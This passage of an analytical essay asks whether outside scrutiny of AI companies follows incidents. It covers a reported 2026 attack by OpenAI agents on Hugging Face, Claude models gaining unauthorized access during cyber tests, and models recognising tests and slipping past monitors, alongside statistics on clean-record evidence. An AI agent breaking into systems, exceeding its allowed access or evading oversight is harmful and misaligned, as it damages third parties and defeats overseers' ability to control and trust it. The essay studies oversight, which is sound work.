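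OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and a lot of scrutiny followed. Neither 2025 nor 2026 was quiet, so the record can show whether scrutiny rises after an incident, but not yet whether it falls when there are none.

### Scrutiny before the attack

In early 2025, the clearest threat to scrutiny of AI companies in the United States was government cost-cutting. In February, Fortune (2025) reported fears that layoffs would cripple the US AI Safety Institute, the federal office with the most expertise in AI safety. The institute's director had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and its parent standards agency had no permanent head. These fears arose from the administration's plans for the civil service, not from any decline in the problems AI was causing.

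Some members of Congress wanted more testing of AI systems before the Hugging Face attack. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were about to introduce a bill for a federal program to evaluate the systems' risks, according to PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025). A year later, Hawley led a Senate investigation of the attack, which had given him a particular company to question.

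The nonprofit METR was also expanding its plans. In November 2025, it told donors that it aimed to produce the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessments of the risk of losing control of AI. It carried out the first one, the Frontier Risk Report, between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was releasing a model, and tentatively planned another for late 2026. Because METR intended to write a second report anyway, its publication would be weak evidence that the attack had increased scrutiny.

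In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, published its latest safety index, which graded eight companies. Few grades were above a C (Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Brundage and colleagues proposed their standards for auditing AI companies in January, and legislators in Ohio, Virginia and Connecticut took up independent verification between December and May.

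By June 2026, the federal government was paying attention too. A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on June 4, with witnesses from Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). Later that month, The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. AI executives who had paid for a campaign against regulation were now asking for formal rules.

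Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed these interventions to fears about cyberattacks. It also reported that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test the most advanced models before release. The article appeared on July 16, a few days after the attack but probably before the public knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. So the leaders of three large AI companies seem to have accepted outside testing in principle without needing this incident to persuade them.

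### The attack and what followed

About 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Decoder reported that they carried out roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the attack also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI didn't discover that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first bad behavior. By then Hugging Face had raised the alarm and contacted the FBI. No outside evaluator seems to have played any part in the discovery.

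Outsiders arrived soon after the attack. Wijk and colleagues first went to OpenAI's offices on July 29, just over two weeks later, and published their report on August 26. But their review covered only seven questions. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. They also couldn't run tests on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

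Politicians took longer to respond. Hawley opened a Senate investigation on September 10 (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Republicans and Democrats separately demanded information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Two days after Hawley's announcement, Amodei and Altman pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, described a race that month to become the industry's accepted evaluators. Candidates included existing safety groups, startups and the contractor Booz Allen. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the companies. The attack had therefore also brought more scrutiny to the evaluators, although Gyges and others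 could have raised the same objections without it.

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, not for money. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, which Altman declined to attend (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president attended and mentioned a "recent rise in interest (and concern)" about AI in his written statement (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

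Proposals for new laws also increased. Semafor reported growing support in the Senate for a bipartisan safety bill, while Senator Bernie Sanders planned a stricter one that would pause AI development. Sanders arranged a briefing with experts in response to recent security incidents.

In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about incidents and safeguards. The FTC had started this investigation during the summer, so it isn't clear whether the attack prompted it. California's lawsuit of November 16 is more clearly a response to the attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article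 *California sues OpenAI*.

### Looking for new problems or dealing with a known one

The argument about decay concerns people who search for problems nobody knows about. Much of the response to the attack dealt with a problem that everybody already knew about:

| Response | Companies examined | Does it search for unknown problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation by Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI | Yes, but only within the July attack and the days before it |
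| Senate inquiries and hearing | Mainly OpenAI | A little, since senators asked for details that OpenAI hadn't published |
| Lawsuits over the attack | OpenAI | Mostly no, though a court can order a company to hand over records |
| FTC investigation | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Possibly, because the subpoenas cover more than one incident |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes |

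A hearing can deter companies from being careless, and a lawsuit can uncover documents that no evaluator would have seen. But neither is likely to reveal a flaw in a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Hearings, lawsuits and news stories increased sharply after July, while the number of people searching for hidden problems grew much less. The main additions included six METR employees at Anthropic and six people from Apollo at OpenAI.

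OpenAI also searched its own records. In September it identified six new incidents and proposed a system for reporting such incidents to the public, with outside auditors for the complicated ones. Like the White House's framework for AI, this system would be voluntary. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that disclosures that depend only on companies' goodwill weren't enough.

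### How much of the rise the attack caused

AI systems became more capable over the same months, which could have increased scrutiny with or without an attack. The government stepped in before the release of new models in June because officials feared what hackers could do with them, not because the models had already caused a disaster. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot" and reported that researchers expected that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improved. People who believe this have a reason to investigate even without another attack.

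Comparing companies is one way to separate the two causes. If the attack alone had increased scrutiny, most of the new attention should have gone to OpenAI, whereas growing capabilities should have drawn attention to all the leading companies. The Senate inquiries and the lawsuits over the attack mainly fit the first pattern. The use of embedded evaluators fits the second. Anthropic's agents had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, yet the company let evaluators in a month before OpenAI signed its agreements, and on broader terms.

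This comparison probably understates the effect of the attack. Anthropic made its pledge two days after the Senate opened an investigation of its main rival, when every AI company had reason to want to look trustworthy. An incident at one company can increase scrutiny of the others, so Anthropic isn't a reliable example of what would have happened without the attack.

Judging by the dates, I think the attack caused the hearing and several lawsuits and brought evaluators into companies sooner, but didn't start the growth in outside evaluation, because METR already had its plan for industry-wide assessments eight months earlier.

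States have also sued OpenAI over harms unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. Florida sued in June, before the attack, and eight more states did so in October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that the October complaints accused OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. These lawsuits are consistent with the idea that scrutiny follows visible incidents, and they show that investigators respond to more than one kind of incident.

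Budgets would be a better test than dates, but it is unclear how much of METR's $71 million in commitments came after the attack. The Belfer Center's collection of evaluation reports ends in August, too soon to show a lasting change.

### Counting incidents

A more systematic test would compare the number of incidents with the amount of scrutiny over many years. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. A separate count by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026 (Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*).

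The database can include only incidents that somebody notices. It is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, as Booth (2026) explained in TIME. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful failures every year and journalists report 20% of them. The database would show 200 incidents. If news outlets assigned more reporters to AI the next year and they caught 36%, it would show 360, although the systems were exactly as safe as before. Scrutiny and recorded incidents would rise together only because reporters had found more of the failures.

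The database's editors also affect the count. They added 108 new entries between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*) and 109 between February and April (AI Incident Database (2026)), or about 36 a month in both periods. This steady rate may reflect how many cases the editors can process more than how often AI was causing problems before the attack. Some entries described older events, and in the second period an editor had been searching news from Southeastern Europe and the Balkans for cases the database had missed.

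Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its underlying database adds incidents to earlier years, so old charts no longer match it. A month that looked quiet to journalists can show many incidents two years later. To test whether outsiders react to a lack of visible incidents, researchers would need the counts as they stood at the time, not the corrected ones.

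Many of the recorded incidents are also only loosely connected to the conduct of AI companies. About half involve systems that generate images, voices or video, and the share that people caused intentionally has grown every year since 2021, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. A voice-cloning scam, for example, counts as an AI incident but reveals little about whether OpenAI's internal monitoring works.

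A simple count also gives every incident the same weight. The attack on Hugging Face would be one entry, or at most a few, among hundreds that year, yet it led to a Senate investigation and at least two lawsuits. If scrutiny rises and falls with incidents, it probably does so with the few that frighten politicians and donors, and there have been too few of those for statistics to help much.

### What bug hunters do as flaws get harder to find

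Bug bounty programs offer better data on how people search when success becomes rarer, because they record every valid report and payment. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other companies. They found that a bug hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same program fell quickly. Companies could hardly raise their bounties fast enough to compensate, so hunters had a strong incentive to switch to newly launched programs, where nobody had found the easy flaws yet.

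Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, also used data from HackerOne and found that programs received fewer valid reports as they got older. Raising bounties by 10% brought in only roughly 1% to 2% more valid reports, which suggests that many hunters care about things other than money, such as reputation or practice.

At that rate, doubling a bounty would raise the number of valid reports by between 7% and 15%. A company whose reports had fallen by half would have to pay at least 32 times as much per flaw to restore them. The 32-fold figure can't be taken literally, because it extends the estimate far beyond ordinary changes in bounties. But it suggests that paying more for each finding is an expensive way to keep people looking at an old program, much as Yin and colleagues' theory predicts.

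These studies support the claim that payment by results weakens scrutiny when findings become rare, but they don't show that a lack of visible incidents drives hunters away. Hunters know how often their own searches succeed, so they may leave a program if they think the remaining flaws are too hard to find, even if its owner has just suffered an embarrassing breach. Some of the decline in reports may also reflect better security, because companies fix the flaws that hunters report.

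Bug hunters who leave one program don't necessarily stop hunting, because they can move to another company or wait for new software. AI companies release new models several times a year, and each release may contain new flaws that are easy to find. If AI bug hunters behave like those on HackerOne, their effort should rise after a release and then fade, whether or not the public has heard of any incidents. No public record of AI companies' payouts seems long enough to check this.

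Bounty programs are also a poor guide to how other investigators behave. A software flaw is usually easy to confirm once found, and the company has agreed in advance to pay for it. An academic who suspects that a model deceives its users has neither advantage, and may give up sooner than a bug hunter or persist longer.

### Watchdogs that stopped

Two outside watchdog projects that stopped in 2025 don't fit the idea that scrutiny depends closely on incidents. If it did, watchdogs should close mainly when few problems are visible.

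AI Lab Watch was a website that scored AI companies on their safety practices. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, had rebuilt the scorecard from scratch before he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The notice on the site included no reason, but indicated that he may return or hand the project to someone else.

Stein-Perlman can't have stopped for lack of problems to report. The best scores on the scorecard were 8% for preparing against scheming models, which pretend to share their developers' aims while working against them, and 5% for protecting models from the most capable state hackers. Companies did better on testing for dangerous abilities, but the highest score was still only 44%. A reader who trusted these scores would have concluded that the companies needed much more scrutiny.

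The scores may even have contributed to the difficulty. Stein-Perlman could keep publishing a score of 5% but couldn't make a company improve it, and a low score that never changes isn't much of a news story. This explanation is speculative, and an ordinary change of plans would explain the decision just as well. But it would fit the Belfer Center's finding that companies rarely attribute a specific response to outside findings.

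Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) retired PARAT, which tracked companies' activity in AI, and ORCA, which tracked open-source software. It last updated their data in September and October 2025. ETO's *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT* cites the work of maintaining a growing collection of tools. PARAT wasn't designed to catch misconduct, so losing it matters less than losing an evaluator would. But journalists and academics could use it for free, and they now have to collect newer data themselves or do without, which makes their investigations a little harder.

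Both projects ended in a year when the AI Incident Database recorded 55% more incidents than the year before. This is weak evidence against the simple view that more visible problems keep watchdogs going. The two closures could have had many causes, and small projects often end without an announcement, as do journalists' efforts when they move from AI to another subject.

The burden of upkeep and the choices of one or two people seem to explain these closures at least as well as the number of incidents does. The Future of Life Institute, which doesn't depend on a single volunteer, published its December 2025 safety index three months after Stein-Perlman stopped.

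## What a record without incidents shows

An AI company can go a year without a visible incident because its systems have few problems or because nobody detects the problems they have. The record alone doesn't show which explanation is right. But it limits how common problems can be, and statisticians have a quick way to calculate the limit.

### What thirty clean reviews rule out

Suppose investigators carry out N reviews, each with the same chance p of involving a problem. If the reviews are independent and never miss anything, the chance that all of them come back clean is

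(1 − p)^N

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If problems were any more common than that, investigators would get a completely clean run less than one time in twenty. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound for a large N is close to

3 / N

This is the rule of three. After 30 clean reviews the bound is 3/30, or 10%. If each review detects only a share d of the problems, the bound becomes

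3 / (N × d)

Thirty clean reviews that each detect half of the problems therefore allow a rate of up to 20%.

| Clean reviews in a row | Every problem detected | Half detected | One in ten detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% | Almost any rate |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 375 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 8% |

The bound is the worst rate that fits the record reasonably well, not the best guess. The investigator who started with Beta(1, 4) would expect a base rate of only about 3% after 30 clean reviews with perfect detection. But the public in that example wanted a search whenever the chance of a problem was above 0.8%. Getting the bound down to 0.8% takes 375 clean reviews, which would cost $150 million at $0.4 million each. A few years without incidents therefore can't show that problems are rare enough to make cutting back on searches efficient.

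The detection rate matters just as much in a single case. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden serious problem. If a search that would catch nine out of ten such problems finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the search would catch only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%. METR (2026) considers "noteworthy absences of evidence", among other things, when judging what AI agents can do. An absence is noteworthy only if the evidence would probably have turned up by now. For example, if agents could easily run profitable companies by themselves, somebody would probably have noticed.

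### Problems that earlier checks missed

Investigators rarely know what share of incidents they detect, but they sometimes learn that it was lower than they thought. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI agents that carried out this search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missing transcripts.

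Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that few incidents of this kind remain undiscovered, but weaker evidence about misbehavior that doesn't involve the internet. The fourth incident also suggests that outside scrutiny can uncover problems indirectly, since Anthropic might not have noticed the missing transcripts if it hadn't been preparing transcripts for METR.

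ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of its models. Anthropic revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap. A lack of alarms from those classifiers during the eleven months would have been poor evidence of safety.

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had similar trouble, even though they knew there was something to find. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, and the AI agents reading the transcripts repeatedly left out evidence. If the investigators had stopped at the first batch of data, their report would probably have been milder.

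A careful search can also miss every problem of a kind it wasn't designed to find. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies test general-purpose AI as if every user were a typical adult, and so overlook dangers to children and older people. Some of these harms, such as dependence on an AI companion, build up over months and can't show up in a short test before release. Williams and Scurrell also cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release. Because their argument relies on selected examples of known harms, it doesn't show what share of problems ordinary tests miss. But it does mean that a clean result should count only for the kinds of harm the test could have detected.

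### Why reviews of similar models count for less

The rule of three assumes that reviews are independent. Reviews of AI models usually aren't, because a company builds several models with much the same data, training methods and monitoring software, so a flaw in one is likely to be in the others. Investigators who use the same tests may also miss the same flaws.

Suppose 30 reviews cover five families of models, with six reviews for each family, and a flaw in one member of a family is always present in the rest. Each review detects half of the flaws. The bound now depends on whether the reviewers miss different things:

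| Thirty clean reviews, each detecting half of all flaws | Highest rate that fits the record |
|---|---|
| Thirty unrelated models | About 20% |
| Five families, and reviewers miss different flaws | 46% |
| Five families, and reviewers all miss the same flaws | 90% |

In the second row, six reviews of the same family would catch almost any flaw, but the investigators have still learned about only five families. In the third row, the repeated reviews add nothing, so 30 reviews reveal no more than five would.

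The incidents at Anthropic show that a large number of clean transcripts can be misleading. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration mistake connected the models to the open internet. A million clean transcripts from correctly configured tests would have revealed very little about what Claude does when a test connects it to the internet by mistake.

Companies still have to draw on experience with older models, since nobody has a long record for a new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current models, given experience with previous ones. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.) A year earlier, Anthropic had similarly extended its finding of very low risk to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic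 Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

This reasoning is sensible but has a limit. When two models are similar, the old one is a better guide to the new one, but a second clean result adds less to the first because the results are less independent. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger.

### Rare disasters

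A clean record is least helpful for harms that are very rare and very large. Thirty clean reviews, even with perfect detection, are consistent with a problem rate of 10%. At that rate, the expected harm per case could be as high as $5 million if a problem would cost the public $50 million, and $5 billion if it would cost $50 billion.

To show that the expected harm from the $50 billion problem was below the $0.4 million cost of a search, investigators would need a bound of 0.0008%, which requires 375,000 clean reviews in a row. At the pace of the reports in the Belfer Center's study, that would take almost 3,000 years, and the models would have changed many times by then.

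Small failures can help investigators estimate the risk of large ones if the small failures lead to them. If investigators know that a disaster requires several safeguards to fail, they can test each safeguard separately, and each will fail often enough to measure. But multiplying the failure rates gives the risk of a disaster only if the safeguards fail independently. An AI agent that deliberately avoided one monitor would probably try to avoid the others too.

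### Judging the risk some other way

Because a record without incidents is such weak evidence about catastrophes, METR relied mostly on another kind of evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made the models safe. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also gave them a worse impression of its monitoring than the public evidence did.

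An argument that a model lacks the ability to carry out a catastrophic plan is stronger than a clean record in one respect, because it doesn't depend on whether investigators would have noticed the plan. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and it gets harder to check. ai.rud.is reports that models scored too close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

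Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for finding out whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may only have improved the models' performance on those benchmarks. AI that helps to build better AI could also change the risk within months. Models often identify situations as possible tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disagree about whether this or better training explains newer models' cleaner results.

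Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, most of which are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outsiders to behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for many kinds of evidence. She also wants them to publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can judge the investigation for themselves. Cotra concedes that her report with Wijk and Greenblatt included an appendix on methods but not the prompts they gave the AI analysts.

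She has a stake in her proposal, since it describes the work she does. But her argument shows a problem with the rule of three that more reviews can't fix. Using the rule requires a number of checks and a detection rate. If investigators can't agree on what a competent check for misalignment would be, they can't reliably estimate either.

### Why people miss rare targets

The detection rate has so far been assumed to be the same whether problems are common or rare. Experiments on visual search suggest that it may fall when problems become rare, even if people keep searching. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, drew attention to this pattern, now called the low-prevalence effect.

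In a typical experiment, participants look through a long series of images, such as X-rays of luggage, and decide whether each contains a target, such as a weapon. Targets might appear in half of the images in one part of the experiment and in only one or two out of a hundred in another. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that this change alone can raise the share of targets people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Targets are even rarer in some real searches. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer in North America can expect three or four cases per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

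Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. The shift was very large, at about 1.8 standard deviations, while people's ability to distinguish targets from other objects hardly changed. According to a leading theory, people also give up on each image sooner. In an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

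The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean some researchers never published weak results. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the others lacked the necessary data.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it among trained radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards when hazards were rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Working in pairs didn't help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven changes to the task, and only one improved detection. In that version,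 which is related to seeded faults, the team inserted short bursts with many targets and told people how they had done, but false alarms also increased.

If AI investigators behaved like these participants, a fall in the number of findings would exaggerate the improvement in safety. Suppose the share of cases with a problem drops from 10% to 1%, and the share of problems that investigators miss rises from 10% to 40%. Findings would fall fifteenfold, from 9% of cases to 0.6%, although problems had fallen only tenfold. This distortion is smaller than the one from treating similar models as independent, but it would add to it.

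The effect could be stronger in AI scrutiny because people who look for deception or loss of control often don't know exactly what these would look like. In an experiment described in *How did I miss that?*, participants searched for specific objects and for anything in a broader category. When the category targets were the rarer kind, participants missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific objects. Offering larger rewards for rare targets helps somewhat, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity influenced people's searches more than reward did.

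The effect was considerably larger when experimenters told participants after every image whether they were right, because each correct "no" reinforced the expectation that there was nothing to find. Outside investigators may be less affected, since they may not learn for years whether a report of no problems was correct. In some related experiments without feedback, people began to count more borderline cases as targets when clear ones became rare. An evaluator who stops finding serious problems might similarly start reporting minor ones, and the public would then see more findings while the systems got safer.

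Evaluating an AI company is also very different from looking at a picture. In the experiment with category targets, more than 99% of answers took less than ten seconds. Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, spent six days at OpenAI, chose which leads to follow, and could discuss a doubtful case or run another test. Investigators who work this way have more chances to correct a hasty "no". The experiments are a good reason to measure the detection rate of AI investigators, but the 30% to 40% of targets that participants missed can't replace that measurement.

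## What happens when paid watchers leave: evidence from markets and newspapers

Scrutiny of advanced AI hasn't yet been through a long quiet period, but share markets and newspapers have already lost many of the people who earned a living by watching companies and governments. Economists have studied, mostly in share markets, whether people do less research when it pays less. They have also studied whether companies and governments behave worse when fewer people are watching, and much of that evidence comes from places that lost a newspaper.

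### Index funds and the supply of research

Index funds do no research, so their owners free-ride on investors who study companies. As more money moves into index funds, fewer people have a reason to pay for research, and prices might become less informative.

Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg (2022) tested this in *On Index Investing* with companies that switched between two lists. The Russell 1000 contains roughly the 1,000 largest American companies, and the Russell 2000 contains the next 2,000. Index funds hold companies in proportion to their size, so a company at the bottom of the Russell 1000 attracts little of the money that follows that list. If it slips into the Russell 2000, it becomes one of the largest companies there, and index funds buy more of it. The company itself may hardly have changed, so the switch helps separate the effect of index funds from that of the company's own fortunes.

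After such a switch, passive funds owned about 2% more of the company and active investors about 2% less. Google searches about the share fell by 3.8%, analyst reports by 10.8%, and views of the company's filings on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, by 14.1%. But Coles and colleagues found no change in how closely the share price followed the company's underlying value, although their tests would probably have detected one.

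The 1980 model can explain this. In the worked example, halving the noise halved the share of informed traders but left informativeness at 0.78. Coles and colleagues added index funds to the model and found the same pattern. It occurs because any loss of accuracy would draw some investors back to research.

Another explanation is that much of the lost research was useless. Looking at a company's filing takes almost no effort, and the people who stopped may never have discovered anything that others missed. Prices would then have stayed accurate even if nobody resumed their research. Data on searches and page views can't easily show which explanation is right, but the two explanations have different implications if serious researchers leave.

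The long-term trend is also fairly reassuring. Passive funds owned 2% of the average American company's shares in 2007 and more than 11% in 2016, while the variance ratio, a standard measure of price efficiency, stayed the same. It compares price movements over short and long periods to see whether they are partly predictable. This test is limited because a price can move unpredictably and still fail to reflect an undiscovered fraud.

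In theory, prices can become more or less informative when passive investors replace others, depending less on how many people leave than on whether they were finding anything. In *More Risk, More Information* (Buss and Sundaresan, 2020), companies with many passive owners can raise money more cheaply, so they take more risks. The remaining active investors then have more to find out, and they research those companies more thoroughly. If passive investors replace people who weren't doing research anyway, prices become more informative overall. If they replace informed investors, prices become less informative for a large majority of companies.

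### When research earns less

Computerized trading may reduce the reward for research more directly. Suppose an analyst spends weeks discovering that a company is worth more than its share price and starts to buy. A trading program that detects the orders can buy ahead of the analyst, who then pays a higher price and earns less from the discovery.

Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, examined 54,879 stock-quarters (one company's shares over three months). When algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference, prices contained 9% to 13% less information before a scheduled announcement, and the loss appeared up to a month ahead. Algorithms usually help prices reflect information traders already have, but Weller's result suggests that they also discourage people from gathering new information.

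The 1980 model can accommodate both this finding and the study of index funds, which seem to conflict, because informativeness in the model depends on the cost of research, not on how many traders do it. Having to share profits with a trading program is similar to paying more for research. In the worked example, raising the cost of research by 28% to 40% would reduce informativeness by 9% to 13%. Weller measured information differently, so this shows only that a loss of that size is plausible in the model.

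AI investigators face something closer to the problem Weller describes, for example when other news outlets rewrite a journalist's discovery within minutes. Under the 1980 model, the lost scrutiny would return only if investigation became cheaper or more rewarding.

### Who replaced the lost analysts

Stockbrokers also employ analysts, whose reports can inform people who do no research themselves. Some economists think these analysts write favorable reports to please company executives. If that were all they did, investors would lose nothing when the analysts left.

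Between 2000 and early 2008, 43 American brokerage firms closed their research departments. Each time, many companies lost an analyst at once, probably for reasons that had little to do with any one company. *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models* (Ljungqvist and Kelly, 2009) used these closures to test a model like Grossman and Stiglitz's. As the model predicts, share prices fell and uninformed investors wanted fewer shares, since they were now at a greater disadvantage to people who knew more.

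Kelly and Ljungqvist (2012) studied the loss of analyst research using three natural experiments, events that change one thing for reasons unrelated to what the researchers are studying. Share prices and demand from uninformed investors fell further when the lost research was more precise, when the company's future was less certain and when more of its investors were uninformed. This suggests the analysts' reports had some value. The lower prices weren't necessarily less accurate, though, since they may just have compensated investors for the greater risk of trading with someone better informed.

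Hedge funds made up for some of the lost research. In *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, Chen, Kelly and Wu found that after the closures, these funds gathered more information about the affected companies, traded more aggressively and earned higher abnormal returns (profits beyond what the risk would normally justify). Their trading considerably reduced the damage to market efficiency. This is the best evidence in this section for the view that scrutiny corrects itself, because new investigators replaced the old ones and earned more by doing so.

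The replacement was incomplete, though, and the research became more private. A broker's client could read an analyst's report and criticize its reasoning, but a hedge fund keeps its research secret and reveals it only indirectly, through the price. Similarly, if public evaluations of AI systems declined and large investors commissioned their own, the public might learn nothing from them.

Brokers' research also depended on a hidden subsidy. Fund managers often paid for it through the commissions on their trades, so they had little reason to ask what each report was worth. From 2018, the European Union's MiFID II rules required them to pay for research separately, so they had a clearer reason to buy less. The free credits that AI companies give evaluators similarly hide some of the cost of scrutiny. If donors had to pay for the credits, they might fund fewer tests, even though the tests were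 just as useful.

### Companies near a closed newspaper

Market studies provide little evidence on whether companies behave worse when fewer people are watching. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, looked for this effect in the factories, shops, offices and other facilities of listed companies. They used penalty records from 44 federal agencies, covering 26,450 violations at 10,647 facilities between 2000 and 2017. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety.

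During this period, 33 local daily newspapers closed in places where Heese and colleagues could compare the years before and after. These closures affected 1,357 facilities in 49 counties. The researchers measured how violations changed at each facility between the three years before a closure and the three years after. They then subtracted the change at facilities in areas where no newspaper had closed, including areas in the same state. Violations rose by 1.1% more and penalties by 15.2% more where a newspaper had closed.

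The 15.2% figure is easy to misread. Most facilities have no violation in a given year, so the researchers added one to each count and each dollar amount before taking logarithms. This method makes a change from no penalty to a small one look very large. Suppose that closures caused one extra violation in 1.6% of facility-years (one facility observed for one year), each with the median penalty of about $15,000, and had no other effect. The method would report increases of

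0.016 × ln(2) = 1.1% in violations

0.016 × ln(15,001) = 15% in penalties

These are almost exactly the published figures. The results therefore fit a modest increase in ordinary violations and don't establish Heese and colleagues' suggestion that violations became more serious. The researchers estimate that the average closure raised penalties by about $1.2 million over three years, but in this example the increase would be only about $30,000. The truth could be in between, since a few very large penalties make up most of the total. Even the smaller effect isn't trivial, because an extra 0.016 violations a year would be an increase of about a tenth on the average facility's 0.16.

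The evidence that the closures caused the increase is fairly strong. Violations hadn't been rising unusually before the closures, as they might have if a failing local economy had both closed the newspapers and led companies to cut corners. The increase was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper and at facilities of larger or more heavily covered companies, which had more press attention to lose. Heese and colleagues also found that violations rose after closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. There is no obvious reason why Craigslist itself would make a factory less safe.

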